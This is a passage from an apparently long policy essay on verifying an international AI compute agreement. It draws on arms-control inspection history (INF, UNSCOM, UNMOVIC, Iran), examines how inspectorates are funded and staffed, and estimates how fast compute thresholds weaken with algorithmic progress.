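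Officials have often opposed inspection for fear of what it would reveal. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without entering a shipyard. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept the same on its own soil. The INF Treaty instead allowed permanent monitoring of only one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles built there.

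These cases are good evidence that fear of spying shaped the negotiations, but weaker evidence that it decided their outcome, because other things changed too. Between the failed INF talks of 1983 and the treaty, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted to reduce military spending.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how the technology itself affects the chances of a deal. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If armed forces and industry use the technology everywhere, a close look gives away secrets about much else. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapon technologies on both points, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Typical results were:

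| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space weapons since 1970: no agreements |

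They found strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 cases. However, they rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only five cases fall in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology has many uses and its versions are hard to tell apart.

Anti-satellite weapons are one of the five. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on such weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. American officials concluded that only inspections could show what a spacecraft was for, and that inspections would expose too much about their other satellites.

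Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But an inspector in an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's army or the rest of its industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would use the IAEA for industrial espionage, but they also thought inspections would usefully reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

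Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because a system's purpose is hidden in its code, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that governments limit what others do with AI rather than what AI others possess, though governments would then discover a violation only after the damage.

Coe and Vaynman's forecast concerns military uses of AI. A compute threshold avoids part of the difficulty because it applies to every large training run, so inspectors need not determine whether a model is military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the period between the wars, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones but would have harmed the civilian economy. A limit on AI training has the same drawback. Inspections could also still expose secrets, because a single data centre may serve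 ordinary customers, researchers and an intelligence agency.

### How spies used the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its long-range missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check on the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and left the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

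A UN panel concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's forbidden programmes were gone, though important questions remained about biological weapons, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Rolf Ekeus, the first chairman of UNSCOM, later called it arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

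Iraq hid parts of its weapons programmes for years, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own to find them, so it borrowed experts, aerial photographs and listening equipment from governments, especially the United States. The Iraqi organisation that hid the programmes also guarded President Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who investigated the concealment therefore learned how Iraq protected its president, at a time when the CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him.

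UNSCOM's leaders knew of one American eavesdropping operation, which used scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraqis sent while hiding things from inspectors. The United States gave UNSCOM the parts of those messages that concerned weapons and kept the rest.

In The Washington Post, Gellman (1999) revealed a second operation. UNSCOM had cameras at distant sites in Iraq, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept Iraqi army communications that had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. The United States did not tell UNSCOM's chairmen about the interception.

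American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely. They also did not want to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it.

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring on 31 October. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the United States and Britain began bombing. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped choose the targets, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its regime. Iraq did not let UNSCOM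 return, and the Security Council replaced it that December.

Fear of spying explains which sites Iraq closed to inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security, such as his palaces. But Iraq also had another reason to resist permanent monitoring. By Coe and Vaynman's account, it planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. They therefore go too far in arguing that, without the danger to Saddam's rule, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. American leaders took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, but after the 2003 invasion they found that Iraq had no such programmes left.

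### What UNMOVIC changed

Governments had chosen and paid most of UNSCOM's staff. For its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), the UN Security Council asked in Resolution 1284 for staff who were international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The UN employed all of UNMOVIC's staff, but governments still supplied about half of them and UNMOVIC recruited the rest through advertisements, according to the Mail & Guardian. About a tenth were American.

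Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, let governments pass intelligence to the inspectors but gave them none in return. In remarks published by International Information Programs, an American government service, he said he wanted several sources because so much of what inspectors hear is disinformation. The one-way rule reduced the risk of spying but did not remove it, because a government that supplies a tip can still learn something by watching where the inspectors go next.

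Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites over the next two months. In a briefing quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Blix reported that Iraq had let them in everywhere, and promptly in all cases but one. But an American invasion force was gathering nearby, so nobody can say how much of this cooperation came from UNMOVIC's better rules. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, a day before the war began.

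An inspectorate cannot simply refuse all outside intelligence. Keiger (2006) compared UNSCOM with the Allied inspectors who worked in Germany after the First World War. Both bodies lacked intelligence of their own, which helped the inspected governments defy them, and both lasted barely seven years.

### Iran's fear of air strikes

The 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors wide access to Iran's civilian nuclear plants but did not let them monitor its military bases. Coe and Vaynman point out that visits to the bases could have helped the United States identify useful targets for a later war.

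Iran now makes a similar argument for refusing to describe its nuclear material in detail while it fears another attack. A useful description would have to include the uranium's location, which an attacker would also need.

The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement still binds Iran, and Western governments reply that inspectors could safely enter the damaged plants. Neither reply does much to address the fear of spying. The agreement does require the agency to protect confidential information, but the agency reports to a board on which the United States, one of the two countries that attacked the plants, has a seat.

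Iran's objection is reasonable for the cylinders of highly enriched uranium, because the attackers may not know where all of them are. It is much weaker for large plants whose locations have been public for years.

### What an AI auditor could learn

Daley's 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, applies these ideas to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. To check the declarations, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its armed forces. Information about how a laboratory organises training would also be useful to its competitors.

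Even sparse records can reveal useful information. The timing of a laboratory's reports may show how often it runs experiments, and a series of outages may show how reliable a country's data centres are. Analysts can combine such records with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and published research. Daley adds that stored data become more revealing with time, because future AI systems will be able to draw conclusions from them that nobody can today. A government that hands over records therefore has to guess what its rival will be able to learn from them years later.

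The compute threshold largely determines how much detail the auditor needs. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes seven hours. To notice it, the auditor would want at least hourly records, or 8,760 readings a year from one site. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a month, so weekly totals might be enough. A low threshold therefore makes it much harder to meet the transparency and security requirements together.

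Daley proposes a design rule called "filterability". Both the technology and the institution that handles its output must be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected side must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they should not have seen. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for frontier AI against a determined state.

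### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Some advocates of inspection think it would add less to the risk of spying than governments fear. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies and argues that this would expose little that a rival state could not already get. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign intelligence services can also bribe staff, break into networks or tamper with hardware. On this view, tools that protect secrets would be useful, but governments need not wait for them.

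This argument is convincing for general training methods, which researchers take with them when they change jobs, but less so for finished models or work a company does for the armed forces. A spy also sees only fragments and may misunderstand them, whereas an inspector with access to the company's records could check each detail.

The two sides disagree most about how long a technical lead can last. Daley thinks that a country expecting a large and lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. AI Frontiers argues that the lead would not last, because a rival would soon steal the methods behind it. The leader gives up little by admitting inspectors if its secrets would leak within a few months anyway, but a great deal if they would take several years to leak.

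### Testing the safeguards

Under managed access, the host hides whatever inspectors do not need to see. In New START inspections, the host could cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. These rules apply to challenge inspections, which no member has requested, so nobody knows how well they would work in a serious dispute.

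For AI, managed access would suit the simplest checks, such as counting chips and tracing cables, which inspectors can do without seeing any code. But a host cannot log off its computers when inspectors need to see what those computers are doing. Managed access therefore works best with methods that physically limit what chips can do, such as the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart describe, because inspectors then don't need to read the operator's logs.

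Another safeguard is to keep sensitive data on the host's premises. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement already lets a country show inspectors sensitive design information on site instead of sending it to Vienna. This prevents an archive from building up abroad, but evidence that the host keeps can disappear, as the recordings from Karaj did. A compromise would keep the detailed logs in the data centre and send only their digital fingerprints abroad. The parties could also agree to delete the logs after, say, two years. That would limit what future software could extract from them, but auditors could no longer investigate an old run.

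Equipment is safer if both sides build it. UNSCOM's relay stations are a warning against letting one government supply and maintain everything. If Gellman's account is right, the host repeatedly took the equipment apart without finding the antennas. As a precaution, the supplier can deliver several identical devices and let the host pick some at random to dismantle completely and never reinstall. This works less well for AI monitoring, because a hidden circuit in a modern chip is far harder to find than an antenna.

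Nuclear scientists have come close to building what Daley asks for. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure the device revealed nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure the light showed the true result. The partners demonstrated prototypes but never used the method in actual inspections.

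Joint work can still make an agreement easier to reach. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force. But Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same for AI.

To guard against spying, UNMOVIC relied most on staff who owed no duty to a government. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a country complies. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep foreign agents out. Employing inspectors through the UN does not guarantee that agents are kept out, since an intelligence service can recruit international civil servants too.

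This safeguard is unavailable when the parties to an agreement inspect each other, because the inspectors work openly for the other government. If the United States and China inspected each other, each would have to assume that the other's inspectors report everything they see, and rely on the access rules and the equipment for protection.

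## How do inspection bodies lose their money and skilled staff?

A neutral inspectorate has to pay its own staff, and most of its money comes from the governments it inspects. A government that wants weaker inspections can therefore approve the budget and then pay late, or insist that spending stay level while the work grows. Both are less noticeable than shutting inspectors out or voting down a budget. Skilled staff may also leave for better-paid jobs, even when no government wants them to.

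### Dues, gifts, fees and levies

Most international inspection bodies depend on assessed dues, the annual contributions that every member owes. The OPCW (2025) divides its costs among members using the UN scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. A few rich countries therefore pay most of the costs, and if one of them stops paying, dozens of small members cannot make up the difference.

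Governments also make voluntary contributions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. France gave it software that checks the quality of the sensors' data (CTBTO, 2025). The EU has contributed more than €36 million since 2006 (EU, 2026), but that averages less than €2 million a year, and the CTBTO's budget is about $139 million.

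Donors also choose what they pay for. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that the agency pays for its core inspections from dues and seeks extra money from donors to improve its methods. Most methods for checking AI training still need development, so under the same arrangement an AI auditor's most urgent work would depend on donors.

A third source of income is fees from the parties being inspected. Countries reimburse the OPCW for checking their chemical weapons stocks and former weapons plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. This income shrinks as the stocks are destroyed, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Fees do not always free an inspectorate from politics. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from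 the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. An auditor that collects fees directly from its clients also has a reason to be lenient with them.

A levy is a charge on an activity, such as importing oil or buying chips. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, collect a levy from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. The companies pay the Funds directly, so no parliament has to approve the money. But the Funds rely on governments to report which companies received oil, and some governments don't.

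### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

By the end of December 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had collected 84.3 per cent of that year's dollar dues and 83.5 per cent of its euro dues, down from 95.4 and 93.4 per cent a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If the dues matched the budget, members still owed about $13 million and €9.5 million for the year.

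CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists the United States among twenty countries that had paid only part of their 2025 dues. The US share of all members' dues is a little over a fifth, enough to explain most of the shortfall. By 23 August 2026, 95 countries had paid that year's dues in full and 27 had paid in part, including China and Russia, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States was in neither group. August is too early to call this a refusal, because the American financial year starts in October and the country often pays late. But in May the EU had already asked the organisation for contingency plans in case dues stayed unpaid.

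Late dues can harm an inspection body even if they are eventually paid. The OPCW asks for dues within 30 days, but late payments in 2025 forced it to take €3.0 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided doing so again in November, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Some members have fallen so far behind that multi-year repayment plans were on the council's agenda (OPCW, 2025). At the IAEA, overdue dues came to roughly €135 million in late 2025, according to a summary by AllMind, which is weaker evidence than a budget document. The EU (2026) also reports that the agency has repeatedly run low on cash.

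The UN itself has the same problem on a larger scale. The United States did not pay its 2025 dues, and China pays late in the year to gain leverage, according to Deseret News' *United Nations faces imminent financial crisis* (2026). The UN also has to return unspent money to its members, which makes the shortage worse.

The usual penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of voting rights. The CTBTO imposed it on the United States in May 2007, when the country owed $38 million, and officials feared that others would also stop paying, The Washington Times (2007) reported. The United States could lose its UN General Assembly vote in 2027, according to casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, but it would keep its Security Council veto. The penalty mostly deters small countries, because great powers have other ways to get what they want.

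A member may leave its dues unpaid because it objects to how costs are shared, even if it supports inspection. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, complains that the United States pays to run its own monitoring stations and also helps pay for other countries' stations, although it has never ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty. An AI audit body could prevent this dispute by subtracting from each member's dues the cost of the equipment that member maintains.

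A larger reserve would also help. The IAEA's secretariat wants one equal to a month's spending, or a twelfth of its regular budget. If a member that owed 22 per cent of the dues paid nothing, more than two and a half months of spending would be unfunded. A three-month reserve would cover one such failure for a year. Members could build it up by letting the body keep unspent money. The CTBTO's members did some of this when they gave up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus, most of it for maintaining the sensors.

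### A flat budget for growing work

Even if every member pays on time, the money may not keep up with the work. For 2026 the IAEA charges its members a total of €146.0 million and $26.5 million for safeguards, or €172.4 million at the one-to-one exchange rate it uses for budgeting. That is about €133,000 for each of the 1,300 facilities it inspects, and the same money also has to cover laboratories, satellite images and analysis in Vienna.

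The IAEA already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and expects rapid growth. Massimo Aparo, its head of safeguards, made the same point about the workload in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But its members have agreed a series of budgets with "zero nominal growth", which stay the same each year regardless of inflation. The EU calls these budgets real cuts that the agency cannot sustain, but it supported the 2027 budget for the sake of consensus.

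The CTBTO's 2026 budget is also frozen at the 2025 level. Its staff have put off replacing sensors by running them beyond their planned life, and the organisation now warns that this cannot continue. Outsiders see little change, since 293 of the 321 planned stations are in place and certified. Managers who are short of money often start by postponing replacements, because nobody notices at first.

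OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to chemical plants and laboratories in 2025 and plan 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent them from completing the 2026 plan.

AI data centres could multiply much faster than nuclear plants. Suppose an audit body starts with 100 sites and enough money to visit each one every week. Its budget stays flat, the number of sites doubles every two years, and the cost of a visit rises by 3 per cent a year. After *t* years, the number of annual visits to each site is:

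52 ÷ (1.03^t × 2^(t/2))

| Year | Sites | Visits to each site per year | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52 | 1 week |
| 2 | 200 | 25 | 15 days |
| 4 | 400 | 12 | 32 days |
| 6 | 800 | 5 | 67 days |
| 8 | 1,600 | 3 | 142 days |
| 10 | 3,200 | 1 | 302 days |

Inflation alone would still leave 39 visits a year after ten years, so the growth in sites causes nearly all of the decline. To keep visiting every week, the body would need 46 per cent more money each year for a decade, which no inspectorate can expect from its members.

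Doubling every two years is an assumption. A strict halt, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would prevent much of this growth, and owners may prefer a few huge sites to many small ones. The example fits an agreement that lets the industry expand and only monitors it. Under such an agreement, the inspection body would have to replace most visits with cameras and automatic records within a few years, and would need money to develop them before visits became too rare.

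### How Iraq's oil paid for its inspectors

UNMOVIC, which took over the inspections in Iraq, was funded from Iraqi oil sales rather than dues. Under the UN's oil-for-food programme, Iraq could sell oil despite the sanctions if buyers paid into a UN account. The inspectors received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds, or $80 million for every $10 billion of oil. No national parliament voted on this money, and it helped UNMOVIC employ its own staff instead of borrowing people paid by governments.

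The Security Council had to renew the programme about every six months, but a country that vetoed the renewal to stop the inspectors would also have cut off Iraq's food and medicine. Iraq could also interrupt the income. It halted most of its oil exports for about a month in 2001 and again in 2002, over political disputes that had little to do with UNMOVIC.

UNMOVIC had a secure income from oil, but Iraq still kept its inspectors out for almost three years, which they spent training and studying old records. The oil income stopped after the 2003 invasion, and UNMOVIC ran on its savings until the Security Council closed it in June 2007. By then its inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than four years. Secure income had preserved their knowledge, but it had also kept UNMOVIC open when it had almost nothing left to inspect.

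The UN could take this money because it controlled the exports of a defeated country. The United States and China would not accept that, but they might accept a milder version, in which the auditor's income comes out of a larger payment that every member wants to continue.

### What inspectors and AI engineers earn

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million. The best-paid inspector earns about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of these engineers. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates can keep specialists more easily because those specialists have fewer private employers to choose from. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, lists the salary of an American nuclear cybersecurity analyst as $122,000, which an international inspectorate could match.

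Closing the gap would cost less than these figures suggest. Hiring a hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a third of the IAEA's safeguards budget. The political problem is harder, because governments would have to let inspectors earn more than the American president, who earns $400,000. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, though they call this a rough first approximation. Many of these staff would count chips, trace cables or check electricity records, and people with those skills earn far less than AI researchers.

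Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited well despite paying less than AI companies. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The chance to study new models before release is probably part of the attraction. An inspectorate whose staff mainly compare logs with chip counts may find it harder to recruit.

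The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The main federal pay scale capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February of that year and soon joined Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Public evidence on turnover at both institutes is mostly individual moves like this one, which is too little to calculate a rate.

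### The OPCW's seven-year limit

Inspectors at the OPCW can serve for at most seven years, even if they would like to stay longer. Its members set this limit in July 1999, on the principle that the OPCW is a "non-career organisation". The decision that put the limit into practice (OPCW, 2003) repeats the principle without giving a reason for it. The limit is probably meant to stop the first recruits from holding the best jobs for decades and to regularly free posts for people from other countries.

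The tenure limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services, and concern about how posts are shared among regions has helped keep it in place. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes talks about letting former staff return. Most delegations wanted modest changes, but some objected that rehiring might further disadvantage regions with few people on the staff.

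The OPCW's seven-year limit on staff tenure caused trouble before anyone had to leave. The organisation had opened in 1997, so many of its first employees would reach the limit at the same time. Javits (2003), in *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, warned on behalf of the United States that counting from July 1997 would seriously disrupt the organisation and sharply raise members' dues. He proposed counting from July 1999 instead. The members agreed to replace an average of one-seventh of the staff each year and gave the director-general the power, until January 2009, to keep some people past the limit. In 2006 they extended that power to April 2012, calling this a "one-time measure" (OPCW, *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy*, 2006).

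When inspectors serve for shorter periods, more of the staff are still learning the job. If 100 inspectors each serve exactly seven years and their departures are spread evenly, about 14 leave each year and the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. If newcomers need two years to become fully competent, about 29 per cent of the staff are still learning at any time. If inspectors served twenty years, the share would be 10 per cent.

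Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. An inspector hired in 2014 would normally have had to leave in 2021, with most of those problems still unresolved.

The members have since admitted, in a decision published by the OPCW (2023), that the policy may make the organisation less effective. The decision let the director-general keep up to ten people for up to three extra years, one year at a time. Former inspectors could already return under a 2022 decision, and in March 2025 the OPCW (2025) opened some posts to other former staff, normally after three years away. No more than 20 of them may serve at once, and each can return only once, for another seven years. The council will review the arrangement in 2027.

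An AI auditor could reserve a fair share of new posts for each region without dismissing experienced staff. Term limits make more sense for the director and senior managers, who have the most political influence, than for engineers who know how a particular data centre works.

### Could a levy on chips pay for an AI auditor?

A levy of 0.3 per cent on chip sales would raise $300 million for every $100 billion of sales, well above the IAEA's safeguards budget. It would come to $93 on an H100 at the 2025 price of about $31,000. But if the agreement succeeded in slowing the construction of data centres, sales and levy income would fall while inspectors still had to watch all the chips already in use.

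An annual fee on installed chips would be steadier. Ten million H100-equivalents at $30 each would also produce $300 million, and the income would rise with the amount of hardware to monitor. Inspectors could compare the payments with their own chip counts. Operators would save little by hiding chips to avoid the fee, since $30 is about a thousandth of a chip's price.

A levy on large training runs would be a poor way to fund an audit body. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million, and a 10 per cent levy on it yields about $112,000. The body would need more than 1,500 such runs a year to match the IAEA's safeguards budget. It would also have a financial incentive to approve runs, since it would earn more by approving more of them.

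Companies should pay an annual chip fee directly to the auditor, as oil importers do with the oil spill compensation funds. If governments collected the fee, they could withhold it, as they now do with dues. The United States or China could still forbid its companies to pay, but would have to do so openly.

Fixing members' dues for five years would give only limited protection, because the US Congress approves spending annually and can ignore an earlier promise. Money that members have already handed over is safer. An endowment of $3.75 billion, a fraction of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, would provide $150 million a year indefinitely if it earned 4 per cent a year after inflation. However, the income would not grow with the number of sites, and members would have little financial leverage over an auditor that did its job badly. An endowment is therefore better suited to paying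 a core staff, with the chip fee covering the rest.

### Borrowed engineers and AI tools

An inspectorate that cannot match industry pay can borrow staff. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization accepts "cost-free experts", whose salaries it does not pay. An AI company could also lend engineers, but the engineers might learn a rival's secrets or be reluctant to offend the employer they expect to return to. The usual safeguards are to keep them away from their own company's sites and to require a cooling-off period before they go back.

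A cooling-off period makes borrowed staff more expensive. If an engineer earning $500,000 works for two years and then has to stay out of the industry for one, the auditor may have to pay for all three. Each year of work then costs $750,000. If the engineer works for five years before the same break, each year of work costs $600,000, so longer secondments are better value. They also leave more time to train permanent staff, who will have to take over when the borrowed engineers leave.

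AI tools could free staff for the jobs that need a person. A program can check every log from a data centre against the electricity records and suggest which sites to visit. The OPCW already uses an AI-supported platform to search publications, patents and news for technical developments relevant to its work. In the flat-budget example, tools that let each inspector do ten times as much would offset about six years of growth.

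The companies under inspection make many of the best AI tools. An auditor that used a company's model to examine that company's records would depend on the honesty of the people it was checking. It could instead run models from several suppliers on its own computers and compare their answers. It could also occasionally insert false records into the logs to test how many the tools catch and whether its staff still notice the ones the tools miss.

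## How do compute limits and inspection methods go out of date?

An audit body with a secure income and skilled staff can still lose its value if the rule it enforces no longer fits the technology. Compute thresholds are especially prone to this because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models every year.

### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

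Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor g each year. After t years, a cap of C operations permits models that would once have taken:

C × g^t

If g is 3, the effective cap grows by a factor of 243 in five years. The ban above 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would then allow models that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the start. To keep those models out, the members would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the present draft lets a developer use without permission.

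The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running at half speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit. The same chips would exceed the reduced cap in three days. To restore a two-year margin, auditors would have to monitor any hardware with more than a fifteenth of an H100's computing power, which is less than one high-end gaming card has. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

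All of this depends on g, and published estimates of it differ widely. The most recent is from Tadepalli (2026), who pooled four earlier estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate between 2 and 6. At the low end, Gundlach finds 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when the data and model size stay the same. The high-end estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work.

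| Yearly improvement (g) | Effective cap after five years, as a multiple of the original | Time until an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP matches a run of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 | 9.8 years |
| 2.5 | 100 | 5 years |
| 3 | 243 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2 years |
| 60 | 780 million | 13 months |

The bottom row can't be taken literally over five years, because 780 million times 10^24 is far more computation than anyone has ever put into a model. Even a rate of 10 a year looks odd over long periods. Ho points out that it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with fairly similar designs released almost six years apart.

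The estimates are poor because the data are poor. Most researchers compare how much computation different models took to reach the same test score. Companies often keep that number secret, so a trend may depend on a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly in this way and finds improvements from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, a result it describes as quite unreliable. MIRI's 60-fold figure also depends on the weight chosen for each level of ability.

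Tadepalli's range is narrower, but it gives half its weight to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers a roughly threefold yearly improvement from the prices of openly available models. Those prices reflect the cost of running a model, whereas a compute threshold limits the compute used to train one. Negotiators could reasonably plan for a g between 2.5 and 10, but they shouldn't write a single figure into a treaty as a constant.

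### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

There is good reason to hope that the threshold would last longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. A modern transformer needed about a sixth of the computation to reach the same result in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain.

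Much of the progress that researchers had attributed to a steady stream of new inventions therefore came from a few old ones, whose benefit grew as companies used them in larger runs. If a treaty stops the runs from growing, this benefit stops growing too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise argues that the improvement measured in the past would have been much smaller without more computation.

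Tadepalli calculates that the remaining improvements, which did not depend on scale, amounted to a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a cap would weaken by a factor of 1.6 over five years, instead of 243.

That is probably too hopeful. None of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out later training, such as reinforcement learning, and did not test the effect of better data. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the progress, and a developer can improve its data without using more chips.

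Existing models also make compute caps less effective, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Ho cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the large one's abilities while using 3 per cent of the computation. This helps a small model catch up with an existing one, but not overtake it. A cap well below the amount of computation companies have already used to train models, like the one in the draft, would therefore weaken faster than a cap above that level.

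The formula also assumes that progress is steady. The transformer alone was worth a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at a g of 3, and a similar invention could arrive with little warning. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research. In Tadepalli's simulations, improvements in software alone set off a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of cases, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for these reasons, and Barnett thinks some restriction is necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. But the main way to check such a rule is to interview researchers, and inspectors would learn much less from interviews if AI systems did the research.

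### What compute records stop showing

A compute threshold works best if most of a model's ability comes from one enormous training run in one place. This described the industry fairly well in 2023, but three changes have made it less accurate.

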